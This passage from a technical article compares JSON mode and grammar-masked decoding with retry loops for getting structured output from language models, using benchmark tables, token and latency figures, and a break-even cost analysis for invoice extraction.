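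| Model | Plain JSON, first try | Plain JSON, after repair | JSON mode, first try | JSON mode, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 35% | 100% |
| Hermes-4-70B | 75% | 75% | 37.5% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The constraint worked for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which a retry loop couldn't help. It also cut the tokens used on the four tasks from 37,705 to 4,440, because the model no longer generated failed repairs.

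Hermes-4-405B did much worse on its first try but ended with a perfect score, using 4,759 tokens instead of 3,252. Matveev attributes the drop to the constraint pushing the model into unlikely text. The smaller Hermes model showed a similar drop and recovery, which suggests a consistent mistake that the models could fix using the error message, perhaps a wrong field name. The prompts described the fields in words and didn't include a schema.

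Repair often did not improve plain JSON results. At least ten models finished with the same imperfect score they started with, as expected when failures repeat at temperature zero. On the invoice task, plain JSON averaged 90.0% correct across all models both before and after repair, while JSON mode rose from 87.6% to 95.2%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B alone accounted for about half of the plain JSON failures on that task.

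Average token counts were 29% lower with JSON mode than with plain JSON across all 21 models, but only about 12% lower when Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was excluded.

The benchmark used the `json_object` setting, which typically enforces valid JSON but not a particular schema, so a stricter mask might have given different results. The repair loop also had an unrealistic advantage because it compared each record with the correct answer. A real invoice program can check the sum and the dates but doesn't have the correct record.

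### Retrying part of an output

Chen and colleagues compared the short retries in MeMoDecode, their system for generating diagrams, with sampling several complete outputs and keeping any that passed. Both methods used Qwen3-8B and the same number of output tokens.

When the task was to arrange a list of terms into a hierarchy, MeMoDecode used about 470 tokens per output because it rewrote some parts, while a grammar mask alone used 350. At an equal token budget, MeMoDecode produced a valid hierarchy for about 93% of the lists, compared with 88% for repeated generation under the grammar mask. MeMoDecode did slightly better on two other tasks and roughly the same on CLEVR, in which the model translates questions about images into small programs.

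Failures repeated in the grammar-masked outputs too. On the hierarchy task, 69% of single outputs were valid, so at least one of three independent attempts would have succeeded for 97% of the lists, but the actual success rate levelled off well below that.

The comparison probably makes whole-output retries look less efficient than they are, because it seems to count several outputs for every list even when the first was valid. A loop that stopped at the first valid output would average about 460 tokens with a limit of two attempts, nearly the same as MeMoDecode uses for one output. But the count also leaves out input tokens, which favors retries because the model has to process the prompt again for each one.

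MeMoDecode's short retries can still take a lot of time when a model makes many mistakes. On CLEVR, MeMoDecode took about seven times as long as a grammar mask with Qwen3-0.6B, three times as long with Qwen3-8B and less than twice as long with Llama-3.3-70B. Nearly all of the extra time went into rewriting rather than checking. On the hierarchy task, Llama-3.3-70B slowed only from 11.2 to 11.8 seconds.

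### A break-even point for the invoice

Suppose a company runs its own model to read invoices, and a record takes 4 seconds to generate without a mask. Assume that every failed attempt takes the full 4 seconds, that failures are independent, that the schema is already compiled and that caching makes the time to read the prompt negligible. If a share $p$ of free attempts satisfies the format rules, a retry loop needs $4/p$ seconds per accepted record. If a mask multiplies generation time by $m$, a masked record takes $4m$ seconds. The two methods take the same time when

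$$p = \frac{1}{m}$$

| Slowdown from the mask | Time per masked record | Break-even acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05× (Luv Verma, lowest) | 4.2 s | 95% |
| 1.27× (Luv Verma, highest) | 5.1 s | 79% |
| 3.6× (Galeone and colleagues, lowest) | 14.4 s | 28% |
| 8.2× (Galeone and colleagues, highest) | 32.8 s | 12% |

The retry loop is faster than the mask only when the acceptance rate is above break-even. If the constraint engine speeds up generation, as Guidance did in Geng and colleagues' tests, the mask is faster at any acceptance rate. The mask is also cheaper at any acceptance rate on an API that charges the same price per token with or without a schema, if the API accepts the schema. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured shorter times for native modes than for retries, but the native modes failed on many more schemas, and a refused schema takes little time.

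The mask doesn't enforce some checks, such as the rule about the total. If records pass these checks equally often under both methods, the break-even rate doesn't change. But if the mask lowered the share of records passing them from 95% to 90%, the first break-even rate in the table would also fall from 95% to 90%.

Repeated failures have the opposite effect. If first attempts pass with probability $p$ and each retry with a different probability $q$, the loop makes $1+(1-p)/q$ calls on average, and the break-even rate becomes

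$$p = 1 - q(m-1)$$

With a slowdown of 1.27, the break-even rate is 76% if 90% of retries pass and 95% if only 20% pass.

Compilation time matters only for small jobs. With an acceptance rate of 90% and a slowdown of 1.05, a mask saves about a quarter of a second per invoice. If a schema takes 3.5 seconds to compile, the mask would make up that time after 15 invoices.

A retry loop can also spend less time on failed attempts by checking the output as it arrives. If the program cancels a bad attempt after a quarter of the record on average, a failure takes one second instead of four, and the break-even rate at a slowdown of 1.05 falls from 95% to 83%. This works for a Markdown fence or a wrong currency code, which appear early in the invoice record. The total comes last, so the program can't detect an error there until the whole record has arrived.
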